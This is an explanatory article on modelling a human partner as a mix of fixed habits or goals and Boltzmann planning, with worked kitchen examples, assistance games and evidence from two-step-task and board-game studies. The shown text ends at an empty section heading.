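# Modelling a human partner as a mixture of fixed preferences and active planning

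## What the model says: a fixed part, a planning part, and how goals are inferred

A model of a human partner describes how a person acts while working alongside a machine, in terms precise enough for a computer to use. Robots and software assistants use such models to predict the person's next action and to infer from earlier actions what the person wants. Many of these models combine a fixed part, which may be a goal, a habit or a preferred way of working, with a planning part, in which the person compares actions by their likely results. Versions of this design appear in robotics, cognitive science and game-playing AI, but they have no common name.

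Suppose a kitchen robot is watching someone walk up to a shelf with tea on the left and coffee on the right. The robot can fill the kettle or switch on the coffee machine, and only one of these will help. Nobody has told it which drink the person wants, so it has to infer this from the person's hand movement alone.

The vocabulary for such scenes comes from the mathematics of sequential decisions. A *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, such as where the person stands, what is on the shelf and whether the kettle is full. An *action* is one step, such as reaching left. The *goal*, or reward parameter θ, is what the person wants. It determines the reward for each step, a number for how good that step is for this person. The person knows θ, but the assistant does not. The *human policy* is the probability that a person with a given goal takes each action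 in each state. The *action value*, Q, is the total future reward expected from taking an action now and acting sensibly afterwards. Reaching left gives a tea drinker no immediate reward, but it has value because it leads to a cup of tea a few minutes later.

### What stays fixed

The simplest candidate for the fixed part is the goal. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the person starts each episode by drawing one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open, and keeps it until the episode ends. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but never the goal. How long a goal or preference stays fixed is a modelling choice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a different preference in every round of a repeated game, and requires only that the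 whole sequence be settled before play begins.

A model that fixes only the goal is a mixture in a loose sense, because the goal doesn't select actions directly. The preference θ sets the goal, and planning towards it produces every action.

A person's action may instead come from a *default policy*, written π0, which describes how they tend to act without looking ahead, whether from habit, convention or (in a computer model) imitation of recorded human behaviour. Someone who has made tea every morning for years may reach left, towards the tea, on the one morning they want coffee. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) distinguish habitual from planning controllers. A habitual controller stores the average reward each action has brought in the past and uses it to choose, which is quick and takes little computation. A planning controller uses a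 causal model of the surroundings to work out what each action would lead to. This takes more effort, but it adjusts at once when something changes. If a flatmate swaps the tea and the coffee and mentions it, a planner reaches for the new place straight away, while someone acting from habit picks up the wrong tin a few times first.

Some work on shared physical tasks instead treats as fixed a person's tendency to keep their own way of doing a joint task. Two people carrying a table through a doorway both want it on the other side, and either of them could walk backwards. If they start with different ideas, one may give way quickly and the other hardly ever. This stubbornness is a trait of the person and carries no information about the goal, which both carriers share from the start. It also differs from a habit in the sense of π0, because a person may plan their approach carefully and still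 refuse to change it for a partner.

### The planning part

A planner, in the definition that *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) uses, is a map from a reward parameter to a policy. Feed in a goal, and a probability for every action in every state comes out. A perfect planner puts all its probability on the best action, which makes it a poor model of people, because a single clumsy reach would then be impossible under the model. The usual remedy is the *Boltzmann planner*, which prefers better actions without always taking them:

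π_plan(a | s, θ) = exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′; θ)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

The *rationality parameter* β measures how strongly the planner favours better actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best action, or is split evenly among the best if several tie. With two actions, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(β × the difference in Q). A person who reaches for the correct side 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so β times the difference is about 2.2. Halving β lowers the odds to 3 to 1, or a correct reach 75% of the time, and doubling it raises them to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. Because the odds depend only on the product of β and the difference in Q, a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

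Papers differ on what "acting sensibly afterwards" means in the formula. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, take it to mean acting as well as possible from the next step on when they compute the value for a person working alone. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* takes it to mean continuing with the same noisy policy. The policy then appears on both sides of its own definition, and more than one policy may satisfy the equation. The two readings hardly differ for a single reach towards a shelf, but they can differ in a long task where bad mistakes are possible. A planner that expects to slip later will avoid routes where a slip would have serious consequences.

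A larger weakness is that the Boltzmann planner can represent only random errors, each independent of the last. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses the formula, acknowledges that it accounts only for non-systematic departures from the best course of action. If a person opens the same wrong cupboard every morning, the model can only treat it as a series of unrelated mistakes.

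There are several ways to repair this. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) applies the exponential weighting to whole policies instead of to courses of action. A person in effect draws one slightly faulty way of behaving and sticks to it, so an observer can learn from a few actions which fault to expect next. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) changes the planning itself. Its simulated person searches only part of the way ahead, acts, and then plans again. This person can naturally reach dead ends and backtrack, and an observer can recognise a goal even from a failed attempt. Another repair is to add a default policy, which can take two forms.

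### Two ways of adding a default

In the *additive mixture* the person follows the default policy with probability ν and the planner otherwise:

π(a | s, θ) = ν·π0(a | s) + (1 − ν)·π_plan(a | s, θ).

The *multiplicative combination* reweights the default by planned value:

π(a | s, θ) ∝ π0(a | s) × exp(β·Q(s, a; θ)),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all actions turns the weights into probabilities. This form follows from planning with a penalty for straying from an imitated policy, as in the game-playing methods of Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*.

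In the additive mixture, either habit or planning controls the person's actions at any moment, and the other has no influence. In the multiplicative combination, both influence every action. So if habit gives an action zero probability, a person in the multiplicative model never takes it, however valuable it is, while a person in the additive model can still choose it when planning. In the additive mixture, ν sets how often habit is in control and β sets how carefully the planner chooses. The multiplicative form has only β, which controls both the influence of habit and how carefully the person chooses. When β is zero, the person acts purely from habit, and as β grows, value overrides habit. If habit is uniform, favouring no action over another, the multiplicative form becomes the plain Boltzmann planner.

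### Inferring the goal

All of these formulas run from goal to action. The assistant needs to go the other way. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) puts the relation simply: planning takes a goal and produces a plan, and *inverse planning* takes a plan and produces a goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how human observers read each other's beliefs and desires. The tool is Bayes' rule:

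P(θ | a, s) ∝ P(θ) × π(a | s, θ).

The assistant starts with a prior, P(θ), which is its belief about the person's goal before seeing any actions. It multiplies the prior for each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have taken the observed action, then rescales the results so they add up to one. For a series of actions, it multiplies by one such probability for each action. If the list of goals is short, a computer can do this calculation exactly.

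In the kitchen example, suppose tea and coffee are equally likely goals before the person reaches. A planner reaches for the correct side 90% of the time. A person acting from habit reaches left 80% of the time, whatever they want. The additive mixture uses ν = 0.5.

If the assistant assumes its partner only plans, a tea drinker reaches left with probability 0.90 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.10. With equal priors, the probability of tea after a reach to the left is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90. By symmetry, the probability of coffee after a reach to the right is also 0.90.

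Under the additive mixture, a tea drinker reaches left with probability 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.85, and a coffee drinker with probability 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45. The probability that a partner who reaches left is a tea drinker is therefore 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.45) = 0.65. A coffee drinker reaches right with probability 0.55 and a tea drinker with probability 0.15, so the probability that a partner who reaches right is a coffee drinker is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.15) = 0.79.

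The multiplicative combination also requires rescaling the products separately for each goal. For the tea drinker, the products are 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 on the left and 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 on the right; dividing by their total, 0.74, gives 0.973 and 0.027. For the coffee drinker, they are 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 and 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18; dividing by their total, 0.26, gives 0.308 and 0.692. After a reach to the left, the probability of tea is 0.973 / (0.973 + 0.308) = 0.76. After a reach to the right, the probability of coffee is 0.692 / (0.692 + 0.027) = 0.96.

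| Assumed model of the person | Probability of tea after a reach left | Probability of coffee after a reach right |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Additive mixture (ν = 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Multiplicative combination | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Both combined models give less weight to the reach to the left, since habit would often have produced it anyway. They differ on the reach to the right. In the additive mixture, habit alone determines the reach half the time, and a habitual reach goes right one time in five. A reach to the right therefore has a probability of at least 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 under either goal, which limits how strongly it can support one goal over the other. Even if the planner never erred, the reach would be only six times as likely for a coffee drinker as for a tea drinker (0.60 against 0.10).

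The multiplicative form has no such floor. A tea drinker reaches right less than 3% of the time, because doing so goes against both habit and value. A coffee drinker who reaches right goes against habit but follows value. The reach is therefore about 26 times as likely from a coffee drinker as from a tea drinker, compared with 9 times under the plain planner and under 4 times under the additive mixture. An action against habit is stronger evidence of the partner's goal when habit influences every choice, because something must have outweighed it.

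The additive mixture also lets the robot infer which controller acted. The probability that habit is in control is 0.50 before the reach, rises to 0.40 / 0.65 = 0.62 after a reach to the left, and falls to 0.10 / 0.35 = 0.29 after a reach to the right. What the robot infers about the person's wish depends on whether the person switches between controllers at every action or stays with one. Suppose the robot sees three reaches to the left on three mornings and knows that the wish has not changed. If habit or planning is chosen at random each morning, the probability that the person wants tea is 0.87. If the controller is chosen once at the start, the probability is only 0.71, because a person who always acts on habit would often reach left three times whatever they wanted.

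People make the same sort of inference about each other. Gershman and colleagues told 41 participants about a man in a new job whose office door jams if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. He knows this but turns it counter-clockwise anyway, trapping a colleague inside. When participants learned that his door knobs at home turn counter-clockwise, 32 of the 41 attributed his action to habit and only one thought he had meant to trap the colleague. When his knobs at home turned clockwise, 27 called it an accident and five suspected intent.

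In another experiment by Gershman and colleagues, though, people were slow to expect habit. Participants watched a character take the same route eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 86% still predicted that he would take it. Gershman and colleagues compared this with earlier work on virtual mazes, in which most people overlooked half of the shortcuts after nine repetitions. The comparison is loose because the two tasks differ, but it suggests that observers lean too far towards explaining behaviour by planning alone.

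Bayes' rule divides belief only among the listed goals, so if the person came for a biscuit, the robot will still split its confidence between tea and coffee. Dragan, in *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, suggests inferring β together with θ as a partial safeguard. When someone's actions look poor under every listed goal, belief shifts towards low values of β, the predictions spread out, and the robot has reason to distrust its model. It still cannot tell what is missing, because the same actions may fit several combinations of habit, preference and bad planning.

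### Assistance games

An *assistance game* combines inferring a human's goal and helping to achieve it in a single problem. It is a two-player game in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward's parameters. Fern and colleagues studied a version of this game called a hidden-goal Markov decision process, and later work calls it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

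*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that starts with a randomly drawn state and parameter θ. At each step both players act, both receive the reward R(s, a_human, a_assistant; θ), and the state changes. The human policy depends on the current state and θ. The assistant's policy depends on the whole history, because earlier actions give it evidence about θ. The pair's score, J, is the expected total of the shared reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The assistant's *best response* to a given human policy is the policy that maximizes J.

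The human model matters so much because, by that definition, a response is best only for the one person it assumes. An assistant trained on the planner-only model will conclude from a habitual reach to the left that there is a 90% chance the person wants tea, and will put the kettle on. Computing the best response is hard even when the human model is right. Fern and colleagues proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete even when actions have no random effects, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

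The formulas above describe a person who plans as if alone, without taking the assistant into account. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how this assumption can mislead a robot that is stacking blocks with a human into one of two shapes. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for shape A, while placing it at the side or on top is equally good for shape B. A flawless lone planner who wants B chooses the side half the time, so a side placement is only twice as likely under A as under B. If the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.25, seeing the side placement raises it to (2 × 0.25) / (2 × 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.40. The robot still completes B, and no assumed value of β, however high, changes that.

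A person who anticipates how the robot will infer their goal has a reason to act differently. Someone who wants B will put the block on top, where nobody building A would put it, so a block placed at the side can signal A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a special class of games, one round of such mutual reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in a single step. The robot's inference from the side placement then assumes that the human is communicating, and earlier critics have objected that this makes it sensitive to whether people really do.

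### Three tests of fit

A formula for the human policy is a claim about how people act, so it can be tested. Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, tested their models of the builder in three ways.

One test is how well a model predicts single actions, measured by *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the action the person took. Lower is better. In the kitchen example, when a tea drinker reaches left, the additive mixture assigns that action a probability of 0.85 and scores 0.16 (with natural logarithms), while the multiplicative combination assigns it 0.973 and scores 0.03. When a tea drinker reaches right, the scores are 1.90 and 3.61. The more confident model scores better on the expected move but worse on the surprising one, so which model is better overall depends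 on how often people make the surprising move.

Another test is whether the model, working alone, completes about as much of the task in a given time as people do. A model that imitates people can predict single actions well and still fail, because small errors can lead it into situations absent from the recorded data, where it predicts worse and makes more errors. A strong planner may finish the house quickly but predict the individual steps badly, since the same walls can be built in many orders and the person has picked one. It also fails this test if it finishes much faster than people do.

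The remaining test measures how useful an assistant is after training on the human model. The researchers train the assistant to respond to one model of the human, then pair it with new partners, either other models or real people. This test comes closest to the purpose of the modelling, but it measures the human model only indirectly, because the training method may be the reason an assistant performs poorly. Simulated partners may also miss the same aspects of human behaviour as the model used in training, so an improvement with real people is stronger evidence.

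## Do people mix habit and planning? Evidence from laboratory games

The best-known evidence that people mix habit and planning comes from a small gambling game called the two-step task. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the game so that habit and planning would sometimes lead to opposite choices.

### The two-step task

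On each trial the player sees two symbols, A and B, and picks one. This brings up either a pink or a blue screen with two new symbols. The player picks again and either wins money or gets nothing. A leads to the pink screen 70% of the time and to the blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The more likely result is called a *common* transition, and the less likely one a *rare* transition. These odds never change. The chance of winning with each of the four later symbols drifts slightly after every trial, always between 25% and 75%, so players have to keep learning until the end.

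Suppose a player picks A, lands on the blue screen through a rare transition, and wins. A habit learner registers only that picking A led to a win, and becomes more likely to pick A again. Psychologists call this *model-free* learning because it needs no model of how the game works. A planner, or *model-based* learner, learns from the win that the blue screen is worth reaching, and becomes more likely to switch to B because B leads there more often. After a common transition to the pink screen, a win makes both kinds of learner more likely to pick A again. Losses have the opposite effect. If a player picks A and loses on the blue screen, habit makes them less likely to pick A again, while planning favours staying with A because A rarely leads to blue.

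Seventeen adults each played 201 trials in a brain scanner. They knew that each opening symbol led mostly to one screen and that this would not change, but they had to learn which symbol went with which screen. On average, a win made players more likely to repeat their opening choice, as habit predicts, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as planning predicts. The habit pattern was clear in 14 players and the planning pattern in 10, and seven players showed both. Players also tended to repeat their last choice whether or not it had won.

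To measure the balance, Daw and colleagues fitted a model that runs both kinds of learning side by side and takes a weighted average of the values they give to each opening symbol:

Q_mix(a) = w·Q_plan(a) + (1 − w)·Q_habit(a).

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure habit learner. The probability of picking symbol a then follows the Boltzmann formula, with a bonus p for repeating the previous choice:

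π(a) ∝ exp(β·[Q_mix(a) + p·rep(a)]),

where rep(a) is 1 for the symbol picked on the last trial and 0 for the other. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59. The median p was 0.11 and the median β for the opening choice was 5.19. With these values, a player who thinks both symbols equally good repeats the last choice 64% of the time.

A worked example shows how such a player differs from a pure habit learner or a pure planner. Suppose the habit learner values A and B at 0.50 each. On each later screen, the better symbol is worth 0.50 and the other 0.25, and the player picks the better one. A win moves the estimate halfway towards 1, and a loss moves it halfway towards 0. If the player picks A, gets the rare transition to blue and wins, the habit learner then values A at 0.75 and B at 0.50. The planner raises the value of the blue screen to 0.75,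 which makes A worth 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B worth 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.675. The table gives the probability of picking A again, using the median β throughout and the repetition bonus only in the last column.

| Last trial, after picking A | Habit learner | Planner | Mixture with median w and p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 79% | 63% | 83% |
| Rare transition, win | 79% | 37% | 76% |
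| Common transition, loss | 21% | 37% | 40% |
| Rare transition, loss | 21% | 63% | 50% |

The habit learner ignores whether the transition was common or rare, while for the planner a rare transition reverses the effect of winning. In the mixture, winning rather than losing raises the probability of repeating the first choice from 40% to 83% after a common transition, but only from 50% to 76% after a rare one.

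In this model, habit and planning both influence every choice, so w is not the share of choices that a player makes by planning. The model is a case of the multiplicative combination. The habit values and the repetition bonus together form the default policy, and planned value reweights it with a strength of β × w, or about 2 at the median values of β and w. The four rival models that Daw and colleagues tested were all simplified versions of this one. None of them let a player act from habit on one trial and plan on the next, as the additive mixture does, so the experiment does not show which of the two formulas describes people better.

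The evidence for a mixture is firmer for the group than for individuals. When the data from all 17 players were pooled, the combined model fit clearly better than either the pure habit learner or the pure planner. When players were analysed individually, it fit significantly better than the pure planner for 14 of them, but significantly better than the pure habit learner for only five. Daw and colleagues estimated that the combined model best described about 48% of the population, with the pure habit learner next at 18%.

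The brain scans complicated the idea of two separate controllers. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, follows the difference between expected and received reward, and the standard account tied this signal to habit learning alone. In the two-step task, the signal also reflected planned values, more strongly in players whose choices relied more on planning. One explanation Daw and colleagues offer is that planning may help train habit, so that a person stores the results of earlier plans and later acts on them without thinking. If so, a habitual action can still carry some information about what the person once wanted.

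### Habit, or a muddled plan?

The strongest challenge to the mixture came from Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, who had set out to study habits. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they describe running a two-stage game of their own and finding effects of reward that neither habit learning nor planning could explain. They suspected that the participants had misunderstood the game, so they rewrote the instructions as a story in which physical causes linked each choice to its result. A poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) describes two versions, one with magic carpets (21 participants) and one with spaceships (24 participants). Both stories gave a reason for the rare transitions, and the signs of habit disappeared with the new instructions.

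In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue that a person who only plans, but misunderstands the game, can look like a mixture of habit and planning. Suppose a player believes that the link between symbols and screens keeps changing. She picks A, lands on blue, wins, and concludes that A now leads to blue. She wants to return to blue, so she picks A again. She is only planning, but a habit learner would make the same choice. If she holds the false belief on some trials and the correct one on others, the fitted weight will fall between 0 and 1. Simulations and a reanalysis of earlier data supported the argument, and they found that participants often misunderstand the task.

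The experiment with stories shows that better instructions can remove most of the apparent habit. It is weaker evidence about what the original 17 players were doing, because a good story makes planning easier as well as more accurate, and people may rely on planning more when they find it easy. However, Daw and colleagues found no significant trend towards habit over the 201 trials, which is a separate reason for doubt because habits should strengthen with practice. They had expected no trend, since the shifting rewards gave players a constant reason to plan, but this means that the task provides little evidence about habits that take months to form.

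Researchers can also mistake habit for planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that, under certain changes to the design, purely model-free learners produce the pattern usually taken as evidence of planning. Researchers can therefore rely on the pattern of repeated and switched choices only if they know what each kind of learner would do in that exact version of the game.

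Some researchers still defend model-free learning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) presents evidence from a variant of the task that people learn directly from reward, while also planning whole sequences of actions as single units. Researchers also continue to fit the mixture. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) studied people with alcohol use disorder and found an average mixing weight of 0.63, along with both patterns that Daw and colleagues had found. But muddled planning would also produce an intermediate weight, so repeating the result does not answer the objection.

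A low w may reflect a limited ability to keep track of the game rather than strong habits. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) compared several laboratory tests of habit and found that people with a larger working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time, relied more on planning in the two-step task (a moderate correlation of 0.41). The distinction matters for an assistant because a reminder of how things are laid out could correct a muddled plan but would do less for someone who wasn't planning.

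### What habit learns

Daw's habit learner strengthens actions that earn rewards. Several researchers now doubt that habits work this way. They propose that habit is mostly repetition, and that memory explains much of the behaviour that looked like learning from reward.

Anne Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants who had learned by trial and error which actions earned a reward. A combination of fast working memory and a slower, habit-like process that builds up associations best explained their behaviour. Neither process worked like the standard algorithms for learning values from reward.

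*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) found a similar result for memory using a different method. It examined programs that an AI search had found for predicting people's choices in a game with four options, each paying between 1 and 100 points. In the standard theory, a new reward slightly raises or lowers the stored value of an option. In the simplified program, the latest reward replaced the chosen option's old value entirely, as if the person remembered only the last result. The values of the other three options drifted towards the recent average reward. The program therefore predicts, oddly, that the latest reward encourages a person to repeat a choice, while the rewards before it encourage switching because they raised the values of the alternatives.

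These games provide evidence about what the default policy contains, but not about how habit combines with planning, because they had no second stage to plan for. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) describes a computer model whose default policy learns without reward, by copying the action probabilities of the model's full policy. The model is closely related to theories in which practice alone creates a habit. Those theories also explain why people tend to repeat their last choice. They treat this repetition as the habit itself, whereas Daw's formula treats it as a small bonus added to value-based habit.

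However, repetition alone cannot replace value-based habit as an explanation of players' choices in the two-step task, because it makes a player equally inclined to repeat A after a win and after a loss. Wins encouraged repetition even after rare transitions, and that needs another explanation, such as memory of the last win or a confused understanding of the game.

The distinction affects what an assistant can infer from a habit. If habits store past rewards, then a person's habit of making tea shows that they have enjoyed tea before, which is some evidence that they will want it today. If habits come from repetition, the person may have made tea every morning only because their last office had no coffee machine.

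### What observers expect of other people

Gershman and colleagues also tested whether observers expect habits under the conditions that favour them. In their shortcut experiment, 264 people watched the character make either two or eight trips before the shortcut opened. After two trips, 94% predicted that he would take it, compared with 86% after eight. The character then ignored the shortcut, and the participants had to explain why. Habit, routine or something similar came up in 43% of explanations after two trips and 57% after eight.

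Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that more trips might also suggest that the character likes the old route. So they told 51 other people that a commuter named Bob might form a habit, and asked how likely he was to take the shortcut after 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 or 100 days. These participants gave Bob about a 30% chance of keeping to his old route after five days, and their estimates rose with time but levelled off at around 50%. Another 33 people answered the same questions in a version that never mentioned habit, and the number of days made no significant difference to their estimates. People know that repetition builds habits, but they don't seem to use that knowledge when they think about someone's route unless someone mentions habit.

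Participants took habit into account much more readily in the story about the office door that jams when the knob turns counter-clockwise. They rated which way the new employee would turn it, from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average answer was 83 if the knobs at his home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise. In the second case, participants slightly favoured the mistaken turn, even though he had been warned. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may expect habit more in short everyday movements than in choosing a way home, but they also note that the story may have drawn attention to habit.

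Participants adjusted their predictions sensibly to the circumstances. For the employee whose knobs at home turned counter-clockwise, the average fell to 33 when he was late for a meeting and turned the knob at once, and rose to 64 when he had plenty of time and hesitated first. Hurrying made no difference for the man whose knobs at home turned clockwise, since habit and planning would both lead him to turn the knob correctly. Participants also expected more mistakes from a man with a lot on his mind than from one who was concentrating. These expectations agree with earlier experiments in which people who had to hold other information in memory behaved more like habit learners.

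Observers seem to raise ν, the additive mixture's probability that habit is in control, when someone is rushed or distracted. A model with one fixed ν for each person cannot capture this adjustment. In such a model, a hurried reach for the tea and a hesitant one would count as equally good evidence of what the person wants, although the hesitant reach is more likely to reflect a decision.

The inference also affected how people judged the man. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants blamed him less for trapping his colleague when the mistake fitted his habit (48) than when it did not (69). Gershman and colleagues had no data on how often real people would turn the knob the wrong way or miss the shortcut, so their results show which factors observers consider, but not whether they weight each one correctly.

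### Planning one move ahead

The planning half of the mixture also needs testing, because a planner that looks many moves ahead may be a poor model of someone who doesn't. New games suit this test because players have had no chance to form habits in them. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Katherine Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 302 people play 40 unfamiliar board games, plus tic-tac-toe, against one another. Each person played a few of the games, once each. In most of the games, players took turns placing pieces on a grid and tried to get a certain number in a row, but the board size and rules varied.

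Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, scores every legal move using only the board immediately after it. The score depends on how much the move advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, and the model then chooses a move with Boltzmann probabilities. Collins and colleagues compared it with an Expert Gamer, which searches about five moves deep and uses a more sophisticated evaluation of positions, and a Random Gamer, which chooses each legal move with equal probability.

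Over 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer predicted people's choices best. Its average log-likelihood per move was 0.51 higher than the Expert Gamer's and 0.68 higher than the Random Gamer's. This means it assigned the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice what the Random Gamer did. Despite its deep search, the Expert Gamer predicted moves only slightly better than guessing.

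Collins and colleagues also fitted a mixture of the three models to each person's moves. The Intuitive Gamer made up more than half of the mixture for 243 of the 302 players, and had the largest share for 16 more. When they fitted the mixture to each game, the Intuitive Gamer made up more than half in 32 of 41 games and had the largest share in another five. It did less well on tic-tac-toe, where few adults are beginners, and on some games in which completing a line means losing. Towards the end of a game, when there are fewer moves to consider, models that searched deeper did about as well.

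This additive mixture combines two planners of different strength with a source of random moves. Players may well bring habits from familiar games, such as starting in the centre of the board, but the model has no separate component for them, so the fitted shares don't measure how often people act from habit. The shares do show that the usual Boltzmann planner, which has accurate long-term values for every action, can mispredict beginners in a way that adjusting β doesn't fix. Lowering β makes the planner's choices more random but leaves its values accurate, whereas a beginner follows short-sighted values.

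An assistant with the wrong model of how a person plans can misread the person's goal. If a beginner overlooks a win three moves away, an assistant that assumes she searches deeply has to conclude that she is careless or doesn't want to win. Her play is consistent with wanting to win if the assistant assumes she looks only one move ahead.

People also seem to expect short-sighted play from others. When 314 new participants watched recorded games and predicted a player's next move, their predictions were closest to those of the Intuitive Gamer, followed by the Random Gamer and then the Expert Gamer. In some positions, the Expert Gamer strongly favoured a few excellent moves that beginners would find counter-intuitive. In others, it calculated that every move would lose against perfect play and spread its predictions widely, while people still thought some moves much more likely than others.

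In another experiment, 238 people judged who was likely to win each game before anyone had played it. Games that the Intuitive Gamer played against itself explained 81% of the variation in their judgements, compared with 65% for the Expert Gamer and 47% for the Random Gamer. The model best matched how much people's answers varied when it simulated about six games per person. Because its search is short, the Intuitive Gamer also played about 700 times faster than the Expert Gamer, which would matter for an assistant that has to simulate its partner repeatedly. Collins and colleagues tested only competitive games in which both players see the whole board, and they name cooperative settings as future work.

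### A mixture written for an AI system

None of these studies fitted the additive mixture of a habit and a planner, although at least one proposal for AI systems adopts it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes an AI system meant to keep people capable of reaching a wide range of goals. To calculate how capable a person is, the system needs a model of what that person would do under each possible goal. An appendix models the person as following a habit that comes from social norms part of the time and acting as a Boltzmann planner the rest of the time.

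Heitzig and Potham argue that human goals change and that nobody can identify them reliably from behaviour. Their robot therefore estimates how likely the person would be to succeed at each goal they might have, without trying to find out which one they actually have. It squares these probabilities (2 is their suggested exponent), adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits. Someone who can get tea or coffee with certainty has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power.

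A person's measured power depends heavily on the assumed share of habit. If only the two drinks count as goals and delay is not discounted, the person at the kitchen shelf, as a pure planner, gets the drink they want 90% of the time and has log₂(0.90² + 0.90²) = 0.70 bits of power. Under the additive mixture with ν = 0.5, they succeed 85% of the time when they want tea and 55% when they want coffee, which gives log₂(0.85² + 0.55²) = 0.04 bits. On this measure, a tea habit removes nearly all of their power to choose between the drinks. Heitzig and Potham offer no human data on the size of the habitual share and leave empirical validation to a companion paper.

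## Assistants that assume one fixed goal and a user who plans alone

Several assistants tested on people use a much simpler model than a mixture of habit and planning. They assume the person picks one goal, keeps it until the task is finished, and plans towards it as if no assistant were there. People often break both assumptions, but the assistants still save them a good deal of work.

### A hidden goal and short-sighted help

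In the hidden-goal decision process of Fern and colleagues, the person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant may do nothing on its turn. After each action by the person, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's goal. Its own actions leave the belief unchanged because they provide no evidence about what the person wants.

The assistant's first model of the person is a Boltzmann planner. To calculate the action values, Fern and colleagues work out how the person would best finish the task without the assistant. The assistant treats these predictions as a small number of imaginary observations and adds the person's real actions to them after every episode. If someone has two equally short routes and always goes left, the model gradually learns this habit and predicts left. But it learns a separate set of probabilities for each goal, so it has to relearn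 the same habit for each one.

Finding the best possible help is too hard to compute, so the assistant scores each of its possible actions with a weighted average:

score(s, a) = Σ P(g | history) × Q_g(s, a), with the sum running over all goals g.

Here Q_g(s, a) is the value of the assistant's action a if the person's goal is g. Suppose the kitchen robot can fetch a cup, which is worth 1 for either drink, or fill the kettle, which is worth 2 if the person wants tea and −1 if they want coffee. If the two drinks are equally likely, the cup scores 1 and the kettle 0.5, so the robot fetches the cup. The kettle scores higher only when the probability of tea is above two thirds.

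This rule is short-sighted because it assumes the goal will become known straight after the current step. A robot following it would never ask "tea or coffee?", since it would expect to learn the answer without asking. Fern and colleagues argue that this often does little harm, because people working towards a goal soon reveal it anyway.

They also proved how well short-sighted help can work in a restricted game. On each turn the assistant offers one step, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. The person accepts the offer if it suits their goal and otherwise does something else, and there is no penalty for a wrong offer. The assistant's *regret* is the number of offers the person turns down, since an assistant that knew the goal would never be refused.

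The assistant keeps a list of the goals that are still possible and offers the step that suits the largest share of their prior probability. If the person refuses, the assistant removes every goal that the offer suited and every goal that the person's own action does not suit. If the offer suited at least half of the remaining probability, removing those goals leaves at most half. If it suited less than half, the person's own action also suited less than half, because the assistant had chosen the step with the largest share. Each refusal therefore removes at least half of the remaining probability. The true goal never leaves the list, so a person whose goal has prior probability P(g) can refuse at most log₂(1/P(g)) times.

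Averaged over all goals, this limit is the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain the goal is at the start. With 226 equally likely folders, the person turns down at most seven offers. If they want one particular folder 90% of the time and the other 225 are equally likely, they turn down at most 1.25 offers on average. Fern and colleagues also describe a game in which no assistant can average fewer than half of log₂ of the number of goals, so there is limited room to improve the guarantee in the worst case.

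The proof assumes that the person accepts every suitable offer and never takes an unsuitable step. A Boltzmann planner breaks the second condition because it gives every action some probability, so no action completely rules out a goal.

### What the students did

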